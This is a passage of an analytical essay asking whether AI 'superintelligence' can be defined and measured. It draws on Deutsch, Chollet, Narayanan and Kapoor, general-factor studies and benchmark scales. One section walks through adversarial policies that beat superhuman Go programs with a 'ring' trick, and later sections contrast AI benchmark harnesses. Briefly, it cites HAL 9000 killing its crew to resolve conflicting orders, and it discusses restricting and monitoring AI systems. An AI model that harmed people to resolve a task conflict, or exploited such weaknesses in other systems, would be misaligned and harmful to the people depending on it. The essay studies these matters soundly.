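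Deutsch guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. On that view, apes already have good enough hardware but cannot explain anything because they lack our software. Deutsch therefore needs a reason to think that no software surpasses ours in the same way. In the book he calls it "my guess" that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, as people are. He also says that other levels of universality are conceivable, and rejects them only "tentatively", because he knows of no plausible argument for them. One Percent Rule's *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity* quotes his 2011 admission that "we do not understand how creativity works". Without that understanding, nobody can prove that human creativity has no limits.

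Deutsch's remark about the supernatural does not complete his argument. The tides are not supernatural just because chimpanzees cannot explain them, and something that only a better mind than ours could explain would still obey natural laws. He is right that anyone could protect a myth from criticism by saying that only superhumans understand it. This is a good reason not to declare any particular problem beyond us, but it does not show that we can solve every problem.

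Deutsch's view also has to limit what counts as added equipment. One participant in the online discussion accepts that he might come to understand anything if engineers slowly extended his brain until the new parts felt like his own mind. But he doubts that this future self could explain it all to his present self, just as he could not have explained to his kindergarten self what group theory, a branch of algebra, implies for semiconductor physics. And if "equipment" may include new software for the mind, the conclusion would apply to apes too, because an ape with a human mind installed could understand quantum theory. Deutsch therefore has to require that people learn the explanation themselves, so his argument again depends on the claim that human learning has no limits.

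### What a millionfold difference would do

Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand in principle, real people have limited time. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (morningstar-daemon, 2025) compares his claim to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, whatever their speed and memory. Writing things down doesn't remove the time limit, because people still have to read what is written. Someone reading a billion-page proof at a page a minute, without sleeping, would finish in about 1,900 years, while a mind a million times faster would need about 17 hours. For anyone competing with such a mind, a proof that takes 1,900 years to read is in practice no different from one that people can't understand.

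Deutsch could accept nearly all of this. He told Patel that we could not solve some route-planning problems in the age of the universe, and that speed and memory are real limits. He proposes using the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Patel doubts that we can expand human brains so easily, and the speedup would also have to arrive before the faster mind had used its lead.

Deutsch's claim is compatible with Bostrom's 2014 definition, which concerns performance. A machine could greatly outperform people in virtually every domain even if they could understand everything it did, given enough time. But Deutsch must reject one form of what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, a mind with thoughts that people could not follow however much time and memory they had.

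### Better equipment, the same intelligence

Some sceptics would replace the term "superintelligence" with "super-equipped intelligence". They point out that researchers explaining why machines will surpass us usually cite faster chips, larger memories and copies that share what they learn, none of which is a new way of thinking.

This observation establishes an upper limit on intelligence only if someone can show that no other ways of thinking exist. One version of the argument defines intelligence as the ability to resolve conflicts among incomplete information, limited resources and incompatible demands, and claims that there are exactly eight ways to do this. On this view, a machine that kept improving itself would get better at all eight but never find a ninth. Defenders of the argument challenge critics to describe a ninth, but we might be unable to do so even if one existed. As another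 participant in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out, humans could not think of an example of something they are unable to think of.

The comparison with vehicles also implies too much. If sharing the same basic operations meant having the same kind of intelligence, people would have the same kind as worms, only with more equipment, because both think, to the extent that worms think at all, with neurons that pass signals to one another. Deutsch avoids this conclusion because he believes people made a jump to universality that other animals did not. Without such a jump, whether two minds differ in kind depends mainly on how finely we describe what they do.

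The same version holds that an answer a machine could never explain to people would be something other than intelligence, perhaps noise. But if a machine designed a drug that cured a disease, the drug would still work even if no one could follow the machine's reasoning.

People who make the equipment argument accept that a large difference in speed matters. They expect well-equipped machines to beat us at many tasks, and think that a badly adjusted one could do damage across a whole civilisation before anybody noticed. Their example is HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which receives incompatible orders and resolves the conflict by killing the crew. HAL can do this because it controls the life support, and it needs no superior insight. They object to the word "superintelligence" because they think it makes people fatalistic. In their view, engineers can study familiar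 faults in a fast machine but could hardly prepare for one whose thoughts they could not understand. Somebody who uses Bostrom's definition could agree with all of this, since it does not require thoughts that humans cannot understand.

### Intelligence outside the head

In 2017 Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Crivello quotes his summary of it in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. Chollet calls intelligence "situational", because a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thinks the environment, not the brain, currently limits what we achieve, and that most human intelligence is stored in our civilisation. Someone with Isaac Newton's brain, born 20,000 years ago, would not have found the law of gravitation, because nobody had yet invented algebra or recorded the positions of the planets.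 *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems that includes using technology.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet within weeks in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owners an almost supernatural ability to shape their surroundings. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's point of view. The reply is strong because a rich culture does little for a brain that cannot absorb it. No chimpanzee raised in a human home has learned to hold a conversation.

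Yudkowsky also wrote that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the perspective of 1517. This example supports Chollet's view better than Yudkowsky's, because human brains had hardly changed in those 500 years, so nearly all the difference came from knowledge, tools and institutions.

Both examples can be right, but they support a weaker conclusion than Chollet's title. A language model learns from a huge share of what civilisation has written down, so it does not start outside our culture. It may lack hands and a laboratory, but people can supply them. According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to keep increasing linearly as civilisation and AI advance. Steady growth would still eventually take intelligence far above today's level, although Chollet would credit the whole civilisation and not a single machine. He also relied on the "no free lunch"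 theorem, which annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who on his blog calls the theorem trivial.

Chollet has a good answer to the point about millionfold speed, which is that the environment becomes the bottleneck. That can be true in biology, but in other fields the brain is still the bottleneck. Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, 60 of thinking and 40 of waiting for experiments. A team that thought a million times faster would still need 40 weeks, so it would work only two and a half times as fast. If the project were in mathematics and only one of the 100 weeks was spent waiting, the same team would be almost 100 times as fast.

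### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the debate should be about power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. Our bodies and brains differ little from those of our distant ancestors, but with technology we can change the planet's climate. They say modern people are in a sense "superintelligent" compared with people who had no technology, and regard AI as more technology of the same kind.

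They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but deny that capable systems must become powerful, because people can restrict what a system has access to, monitor it and make it stop automatically when something goes wrong. Many people who worry about superintelligence expect such restrictions to fail, so they concentrate on giving the system safe goals.

Intelligence can increase for a while without a matching increase in power. In July 2026, Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* reported that an AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old mathematical problem, while ordinary life and employment had changed little and productivity growth was decent but not amazing. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor on power, though the same article concludes that people have built machines "smarter than we are". It is also too early to expect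 much more, since by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, electricity took nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first power station to show up in productivity statistics.

The psychologist Steven Pinker shares some of their doubts. Like Kelly, he objects to treating intelligence as a single rising quantity, and he argues that any intelligent system has to learn about the world by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes this objection in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that if successors keep improving, one will eventually be more intelligent than people. This is a fair answer to anyone who says the comparison is meaningless, but it leaves open how much such a machine could do before it had to wait for an experiment.

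Narayanan and Kapoor make the bolder claim that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. This is almost bound to be true, because people who have the AI can simply use its answers. Genewein and colleagues had to deny the human team modern AI for the same reason. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess a human on a mixed team can hardly do better than defer to the machine, which is the situation that the "human obsolescence" definition describes. Their view is substantial because they also claim that few real tasks are like chess.

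### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor turn that claim into two predictions. They say AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They say the same about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Their reason is that forecasting and persuasion both have a large "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid because the events are partly random. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given all the information anybody could obtain. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and expect a score of 0.21, while a good human forecaster who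 said 65% would expect 0.2125. If human teams are already this close, even an unlimited mind could barely improve on them.

The other prediction is limited to persuading people "against their own self-interest". Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some tests of AI persuasion ask people only whether they believe a claim, or whether they will give up a £20 bonus to charity, and people often give to charity anyway, so an AI could do very well on such tests without contradicting the prediction. The two also admit that they have not settled how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as running out of patience.

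Alexander objected that evolution on the African savannah never selected people for the best possible Brier score, so there is no reason to think humans achieved it. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September 2025, in a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They said they had never meant the ability of an unaided brain, and that the irreducible error is not fixed, since better polls allow better forecasts. They argued that forecasting, unlike chess, rewards good data and training more than huge amounts of calculation, and added that AI research might itself improve the training of human forecasters. This clarifies the prediction but also makes it harder to test, because every advance in AI can also raise the human score that AI has to beat.

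In the same guide they describe superintelligence as "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". These are different claims, and the predictions support only the claim that it is impossible. Predicting that AI will not far outperform human teams at forecasting makes sense only if the idea of AI doing so is coherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not announced a change to either prediction. Their *At a glance*, which lists their main essays up to August 2026, includes none presented as a revision. Critics think they should revise the predictions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the predictions have been falsified or soon will be, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* claims that machines have overtaken the best human forecasters.

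Of all these sceptics, Narayanan and Kapoor have the most reason to reject the reply about millionfold speed. They say that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and that where a task needs superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people can build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and keep control of the rest. But speed also allows more preparation. A machine a million times faster than a human team could put the equivalent of 19,000 years of thought into a forecast due in a week. That would be a great advantage unless the team's forecast were already about as good as possible, so their answer depends on whether they are right about the irreducible error.

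Some readers suspect that they have nevertheless conceded the main point. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* argues that Narayanan seems to expect gradual progress over a few decades to AGI, or something very like it, and that "normal" is an odd word for machines that could replace people in much of their work. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan says that AI may be as transformative as electricity, but that the transformation will take decades because so many bottlenecks delay the effects of a capable system. He therefore concedes that AI may change a great deal, but not that machines working alone will far outperform people working with machines.

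He and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote to the 2025 guide that their whole thesis may be mistaken, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" some such break with the past occurs. He ends the talk with a vision of "co-superintelligence", which humans and AI would achieve together.

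## Whether abilities can be ranked on a single scale

Pinker, Kelly, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to treating intelligence as one quantity that rises from mice to people and on to machines. Anyone can still rank minds by adding up their weighted scores on a list of tasks, but other tasks or weights may give a different order. So the question is whether minds with different strengths can be ranked without relying on a choice that someone could just as reasonably have made differently.

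Minds could be ranked on a single scale if abilities rise and fall together. A mind that was good at one task would then be good at the rest, so the weight given to each task in an overall score would hardly matter. One mind could also rank above another by being better at every task, whether or not abilities usually go together. Psychologists have studied for over a century whether people's abilities go together, and researchers have since studied the same question in other primates and AI models.

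### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who score well on one kind of mental test tend to score well on others. The correlation between two sets of scores measures this tendency. It is 1 when the scores rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when there is no such tendency, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Psychologists have found overwhelmingly positive correlations across many sets of tests, populations and cultures (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). They summarise the pattern with a general factor, or g, a single variable that accounts for much of it.

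To extract the factor, a researcher first rescales the tests so that each has the same average and spread, and calculates the correlation between every pair. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. This is the first principal component, and its importance is the share of all the variation in the scores that it captures. The second component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, and so on. Factor analysis is a closely related method that also allows for variation specific to each test.

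Suppose every pair of k tests has the same positive correlation r. The first principal component then weights all the tests equally, and its share of the variance is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. With ten tests and a correlation of 0.5, that is 55%. If the ten tests were uncorrelated, each component would capture 10%. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the first component's typical share in people.

In people, the choice of tests also has little effect on the general factor. Krakauer cites a 2004 study of test batteries that psychologists had built independently to measure different abilities. The general factors from these batteries correlated at more than 0.95.

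A factor summarises scores without explaining them. Spearman thought that people had different amounts of a "mental energy", and others have suggested processing speed or a particular brain network. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed an alternative that doesn't require a single underlying cause. If the mind has 100 small skills that vary independently, and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests will share about 25 skills and their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Ten such tests would produce a general factor that accounts for about 55% of the variation in scores, even though none of the skills is general.

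This dispute matters little for ranking people but a great deal for ranking anything else. If g is one thing that brains have in different amounts, a machine might have more of it than any person. If g comes from the overlap between human skills, a machine made of different parts may have nothing that corresponds to it.

### Other primates

Reader, Hager and Laland published a general intelligence score for primate species in 2011. According to *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, it combines behaviours that matter in the animals' natural lives, while an alternative by Deaner and colleagues combines results from laboratory tasks. Reader and Laland had earlier collected reports of innovation, tool use and social learning, and *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that they found significant positive correlations between the three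 across primates. But chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of the recorded cases of tool use, so these few groups may strongly influence the result.

Correlations between species also can't show whether an individual animal that is good at one thing tends to be good at others. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) criticised most comparative studies for looking at rodents or at differences between larger groups of animals, and called for tests of individuals within one primate species. In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) reanalysed the scores of individual animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks. They found evidence for differences between species and for a factor specific to each domain, such as memory or self-control. An animal's species therefore only partly predicts how well it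 will do.

One comparison suggests that a ranking does not need a general factor. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues with children aged two and a half, chimpanzees and orangutans. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on problems with physical objects, but the children did much better on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues saw no support for general intelligence in these results. Even so, the children rank above the chimpanzees under almost any weighting of physical and social problems.

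### A general factor in AI benchmarks

For AI, models take the place of people, and benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, take the place of psychological tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the scores behind its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one number. Epoch kept only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. It did not state how many models remained. The first component captured about half the variation in scores and gave every benchmark a positive weight.

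The second component was only borderline statistically significant. Models that scored highly on it were good at "agentic" tasks, such as operating a computer over many steps, but worse at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five lowest were all OpenAI models, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness".

Other studies report a stronger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Krakauer's first component accounts for 90%, but he had complete results for only 19 models on five benchmarks. His second component, which accounts for 7%, separates simple arithmetic problems and short programming tasks from harder mathematics and science. The *ADELE technical blog*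 contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from the same year that found only one, and attributes such conflicts to the tests and models that researchers happen to include.

Part of the general factor reflects progress over time. A model from 2019 is worse than one from 2025 at almost everything, so including both in the sample makes unrelated benchmarks look connected. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks and gives this warning about its result. When Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so something besides release date must also connect the scores. He also found that the share was 92% among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 but 64% among four later ones, though he warns that these samples are too small to establish a change.

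Epoch offers two explanations for what remains. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on tasks that seem unrelated. In a "contingent" world, developers have to improve each ability separately, and they work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at mathematics. A better test would be an unusual task that no developer had trained for. If the general score predicted the results, that would favour the deep explanation.

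If models' abilities rise together only because developers choose to improve them all, a ranking of today's models partly reflects how much their developers spent. The ranking could fail for a model whose developer had different goals.

### A mind from outside the population

A factor describes how the members of a population differ from one another, so it may not apply to a mind outside that population. Suppose two tests have a correlation of 0.8 among people, so that the general factor captures 90% of the variation in their scores. If a machine scores four standard deviations above the human average on one test and four below it on the other, its general score is exactly average, because the general factor does not measure the gap between the two scores. Among people, that gap has a standard deviation of about 0.63 on the same scale, so the machine's gap of eight is nearly 13 standard deviations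 from the human average.

AI models produce profiles like this, though less extreme ones. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 language models written versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with human data. The models correctly repeated 75% of nine-digit lists, while people repeated 33%. But the models correctly reversed only 61% of three-digit lists, while people reversed 96%. A person who can repeat nine digits will hardly ever fail to reverse three. These figures do not measure memory, because the digits stayed visible to the models, and the study tested only models that anyone can download, not the most capable systems of 2026. Still, the results show that success on one task can predict success on another in people but not in AI models.

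Hou and colleagues also grouped the tasks into categories psychologists use, such as working memory and social reasoning. These groups did not reliably predict how an untested family of models would score any better than random groups of the same sizes did. Larger models tended to score higher, but they were not consistently more like people.

A factor also leaves out whatever everyone can do. Nearly every sighted adult can tell a cup from the table it stands on, so a test of this would show no differences between people and have no influence on g. If a machine couldn't do it, its general score would be no lower. Similarly, once every leading AI model scores close to 100% on a benchmark, the benchmark is useless for finding factors, as Krakauer points out, though the ability it tests is as important as before.

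So we can't use the evidence from humans to place a machine on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same point about IQ tests, whose scores correlate with other abilities at best "in one species".

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

Comparing minds at a single task does not always produce a ranking either. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture the opponent's by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers changed KataGo to prevent this, they trained a second attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring.

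The first attack worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, but the ring attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo when it was playing well above the level of the best humans. The ring attack still won 72% of games when KataGo considered ten million positions for each move. Yet amateurs can beat both attackers, because the attackers play Go badly apart from their tricks. Human experts learned the ring trick and consistently beat KataGo and other superhuman programs with it, without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs the trick works against.

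An amateur therefore beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur. If being better at Go means winning, we can't rank these three. We could rank them by their average results against many opponents, but we would have to decide how much each kind of opponent should count. KataGo does far better than any human against ordinary players, but it does worse against players who know the trick than a novice who has learned to defend against it.

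Fixing the weakness has been hard. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker, but after some further training the attacker won 92% of games again.
- The researchers then put a program through nine rounds in which it and an attacker took turns to improve. A new attacker beat the result in 81% of games, at less than 5% of the computing cost of training the defender.
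- Finally, they built a Go program with a different kind of neural network, in case the usual kind was to blame. Ring attacks beat that too.

Nobody appears to have published a complete fix since. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself and so rarely faces an opponent that plays differently.

### One model with two scores

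A score also depends on the software around a model, called a harness. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The standard harness works the same way for every company's model, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

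The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in OpenAI's, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the gap. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points more than its best score in the standard one.

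OpenAI had already described this effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the software kept the model's reasoning after each action and summarised old moves instead of deleting them (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's tests of Astra support its explanation.

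A person who forgot their reasoning after every move and had only a few notes would also play worse, but we wouldn't conclude that they had become less intelligent. ARC Prize uses the standard harness because it wants to compare models under the same conditions, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that set-up. Testers have to decide whether to rank models alone or with the software that suits them, just as they have to decide whether people may use tools.

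A record score on one benchmark does not put a model first overall. TNW reported that Astra was five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

The two set-ups themselves are easy to rank. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning, and OpenAI's set-up scored higher and cost less at every level. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on how much each level matters or how many dollars a percentage point is worth.

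### When every weighting agrees

One mind dominates another if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. In that case, no way of weighting the tasks can put the other mind ahead. Suppose we test a person and two AI systems on three tasks. The last three columns combine the scores with equal weights, with 80% of the weight on translation and 10% on each other task, and with 80% on planning and 10% on each other task.

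| | Translation | Diagnosis | Planning | Equal weights | Mostly translation | Mostly planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50 | 70 | 60 | 60 | 53 | 60 |
| Uneven system | 95 | 80 | 30 | 68.3 | 87 | 41.5 |
| All-round system | 70 | 75 | 65 | 70 | 70 | 66.5 |

The uneven system beats the person on two of the weightings and loses on the third. The all-round system dominates the person, so it wins on all three and would win on any other. If xᵢ is its score on task i, yᵢ is the person's score and wᵢ is the weight, its lead is the sum of wᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ). Weights are never negative, and here every difference is positive, so the sum must be positive. But when each of two minds leads at some task, we can put either one ahead by giving enough weight to a task where it leads. All weightings therefore agree only when one mind dominates the other or their scores are identical.

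Dominance works even on ordinal scales, since it requires only knowing who did better at each task. The rule for combining scores does not have to be an average, either. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a formula that gives a low overall score to any mind that is very bad at something important, however well it does elsewhere. The all-round system would still score at least as high as the person under this formula, or under any other rule that never penalises a mind for doing better at a task.

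Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right about the uneven system, because whether it ranks above or below the person depends entirely on how the abilities are weighted. But their argument does not affect the all-round system. If intelligence has many dimensions, we cannot rank every pair of minds without choosing weights, but we can still rank some. The two AI systems in the table cannot be ranked against each other this way, even though only the all-round one is clearly ahead of the person.

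More pairs of minds can be ranked this way when abilities are closely correlated. If two minds each had an even chance of leading at each of 20 unrelated tasks, one of them would lead at all 20 only about once in 524,000 comparisons. This would happen much more often if abilities had a strong general factor, though two minds can sometimes be ranked without a general factor.

A long list of tasks makes dominance hard even for a very capable system. If a system had an independent 95% chance of beating people at each of 100 tasks, its chance of beating them at all 100 would be about 0.6%. A definition of superintelligence that required strict dominance would exclude a machine that lost at a single unusual task, so Bostrom has good reason to write "virtually all".

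### What "virtually all" lets back in

Once a definition allows a system to be worse than people at some tasks, the weights matter again, though usually not much. Suppose a system is 20 points ahead of people on 98 tasks and 60 points behind on the other two. People have the higher weighted average only if those two tasks carry more than a quarter of the total weight, compared with 2% under equal weighting. Someone could choose such weights but would need to justify them.

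Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are a real example. With OpenAI's set-up, it used fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person who completed them, and about half as many on average. Few people would deny that Astra was more efficient at these games overall, despite the other 4%. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI.

Rankings based on nearly every task can also form a circle, as the Go results do. Suppose three minds score 3, 2, 1 and 2, 1, 3 and 1, 3, 2 on the same three tasks. Each beats the next at two tasks out of three, and the last beats the first. This can never happen with dominance. A higher standard also makes circles harder to form. If each mind must beat the next at 98% of tasks, a circle needs at least 50 minds. Circles are therefore not a serious worry when comparing people with one machine.

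A single weak ability matters much more when a task depends on several abilities in turn. Suppose a plan has ten steps that each need a different skill. A person with a 90% chance of success at each step will complete the plan about 35% of the time. A machine with a 99% chance at nine of the steps and a 10% chance at the tenth will complete it only about 9% of the time, even though it is better than the person at nine of the ten skills.

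Weaknesses also matter when an opponent can choose where to compete. KataGo can beat almost anyone who plays ordinary Go, but an opponent who knows the ring trick will play for it every time. That one weakness then nearly decides the result, and KataGo's superiority in the rest of the game doesn't help it.

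## Whether the distance above the human level can be measured

A machine that beat people at every task might still be only slightly ahead of them. Good and Bostrom both required a superintelligence to be far ahead, and we can only check that with a scale that continues past the best human. Many familiar scales stop there, because psychologists designed them to compare people with one another.

### IQ beyond the human range

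In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines learning that a future AI has an IQ of 6,455. He thinks we would still have no idea what it could do, since it might be superb at IQ questions and bad at most other things.

An IQ of 6,455 has no meaning, because an IQ is a rank in a population. A score of 6,455 would be about 424 standard deviations above average. On a bell curve, only one person in roughly 10^38,980 would rank that high, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. A tester also can't work out the IQ from the machine's marks. If the best person gets 58 questions right out of 60 and the machine gets all 60, the test was too easy for the machine. The tester could add harder questions, but if no human can answer them, the tester can't convert the extra marks into a rank among humans.

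The physicist Stephen Hsu has nevertheless argued that humans could reach IQs of 1,000 or more. In his 2014 Nautilus article, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, he starts from evidence that thousands of genetic variants each raise or lower intelligence slightly. He estimates that there are perhaps 10,000 of these variants, with a large margin of error, and assumes that their effects add up.

Hsu's calculation is like counting heads in 10,000 coin tosses. The average is 5,000 heads and the standard deviation is 50, so 10,000 heads would be 100 standard deviations above average. Similarly, he estimates that someone with the favourable version of every genetic variant might be about 100 standard deviations above average in cognitive ability. If genes explained only half of the variation in IQ, the same calculation would give about 71, still far outside anything psychologists have observed.

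Hsu supports this with examples from farming. Breeders have shifted some populations of plants and animals by as much as 30 standard deviations, and broiler chickens have more than quadrupled in size since 1957. This is good evidence that selection can take a trait well beyond its original range. But we know what 30 standard deviations of weight amount to because we can convert them into kilograms, and we have no such unit for intelligence.

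Height is a better test of the assumption that the effects keep adding up because, according to Hsu, thousands of genes control it in the same way. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a man 100 standard deviations above average would be nearly nine metres tall. He could not stand up, because weight increases much faster with height than bone strength does. The effects on height must therefore stop adding up long before 100 standard deviations, and those on intelligence might too.

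Freethought Blogs' *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube* (2016) ridicules Hsu for predicting IQs of about 1,000 without knowing what that would mean. It also claims that nobody really knows what an IQ of 100 means, but a score of 100 means average performance for one's age. Hsu had already conceded that IQ scores may mean nothing in the range he was discussing. He was confident only that the people he was predicting would be more able than any of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived.

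That claim requires a much weaker assumption about genetics. On a bell curve, the most able of 100 billion people would be about 6.7 standard deviations above average, so the genetic effects would have to keep adding up only as far as about 7 standard deviations instead of 100. This is far more plausible, but it only puts the engineered person at the top of the ranking, without showing how far above everyone else they would be.

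Differences in test scores predict later achievement even near the top of the human range. Hsu cites a long-running study of children who scored in the top 1% before age 13. Those in the top fifth of this group were later 18 times as likely as those in the bottom fifth to earn a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and six times as likely to hold a patent. Nobody can collect such data above the human range, so we cannot assume that the trend would continue there.

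Hsu also describes a scale with no built-in top. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau graded theorists from 1 to 5, with each class having ten times the impact of the one below. He gave Einstein 0.5 and himself 2.5, so he thought Einstein had 100 times his own impact. A machine with a grade of −0.5 would have ten times Einstein's. Unlike an IQ, this grade doesn't require a larger population, but someone has to judge impact, and Landau used his own opinion.

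### Elo ratings

Chess has a less subjective scale that also continues upward. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rates players by their results against one another. If two players have ratings R₁ and R₂, the expected score of the player rated R₁, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400))

Two players with equal ratings should each average half a point per game. A player rated 400 points above their opponent should average about 0.91, and one rated 800 points above should average about 0.99. When a player scores more than expected, the system raises their rating.

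Magnus Carlsen's chess rating is around 2,840, while computer rating lists put the strongest programs at around 3,640. That 800-point gap means Carlsen would expect to score one point in 101 games, for example from two draws and 99 losses. Programs can also be rated by playing each other, without any humans. If a new program scored ten points for every one scored by today's best, its rating would be about 4,040, although a person would lose almost every game to either program.

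The comparison with Carlsen is rough because people mostly earn their ratings against other people, and programs earn theirs against other programs. The formula also assumes that rating leads add up. If one player is 400 points above a second, who is 400 above a third, the formula predicts that the first will score 99% against the third. This assumption can fail badly, since KataGo beats human amateurs, who beat the attacker program that beats KataGo.

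A rating gap also depends on what counts as a game. Suppose one player beats another 60% of the time, with no draws, which gives a gap of about 70 points. If they instead play nine-game matches and we count only match wins, the better player wins 73% of the time and the gap becomes 176 points. Their abilities haven't changed, but luck matters less in a longer contest. An Elo lead therefore predicts results only in a particular kind of contest, so we can't compare 800 points in chess with 800 points in poker.

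### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tasks have no opponent. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index handles this by treating each benchmark a little like an opponent with a fixed rating. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows this curve:

Score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores at once. Two models can be compared even if they share no benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. Genewein and colleagues call the technique "benchmark stitching" and consider it a sound way to extrapolate progress. The curve depends only on the difference between C and D, so Epoch had to choose the units. It assigned 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, much as the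 Celsius scale assigns 0 and 100 to the freezing and boiling points of water.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a = 0.1. A model at 140 would score 50%, one at 150 73%, one at 160 88%, and one at 170 95%. Each ten-point step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7 but adds less and less to the score. Near 100%, a few errors in the answer key can hide a large difference in capability, so Epoch needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

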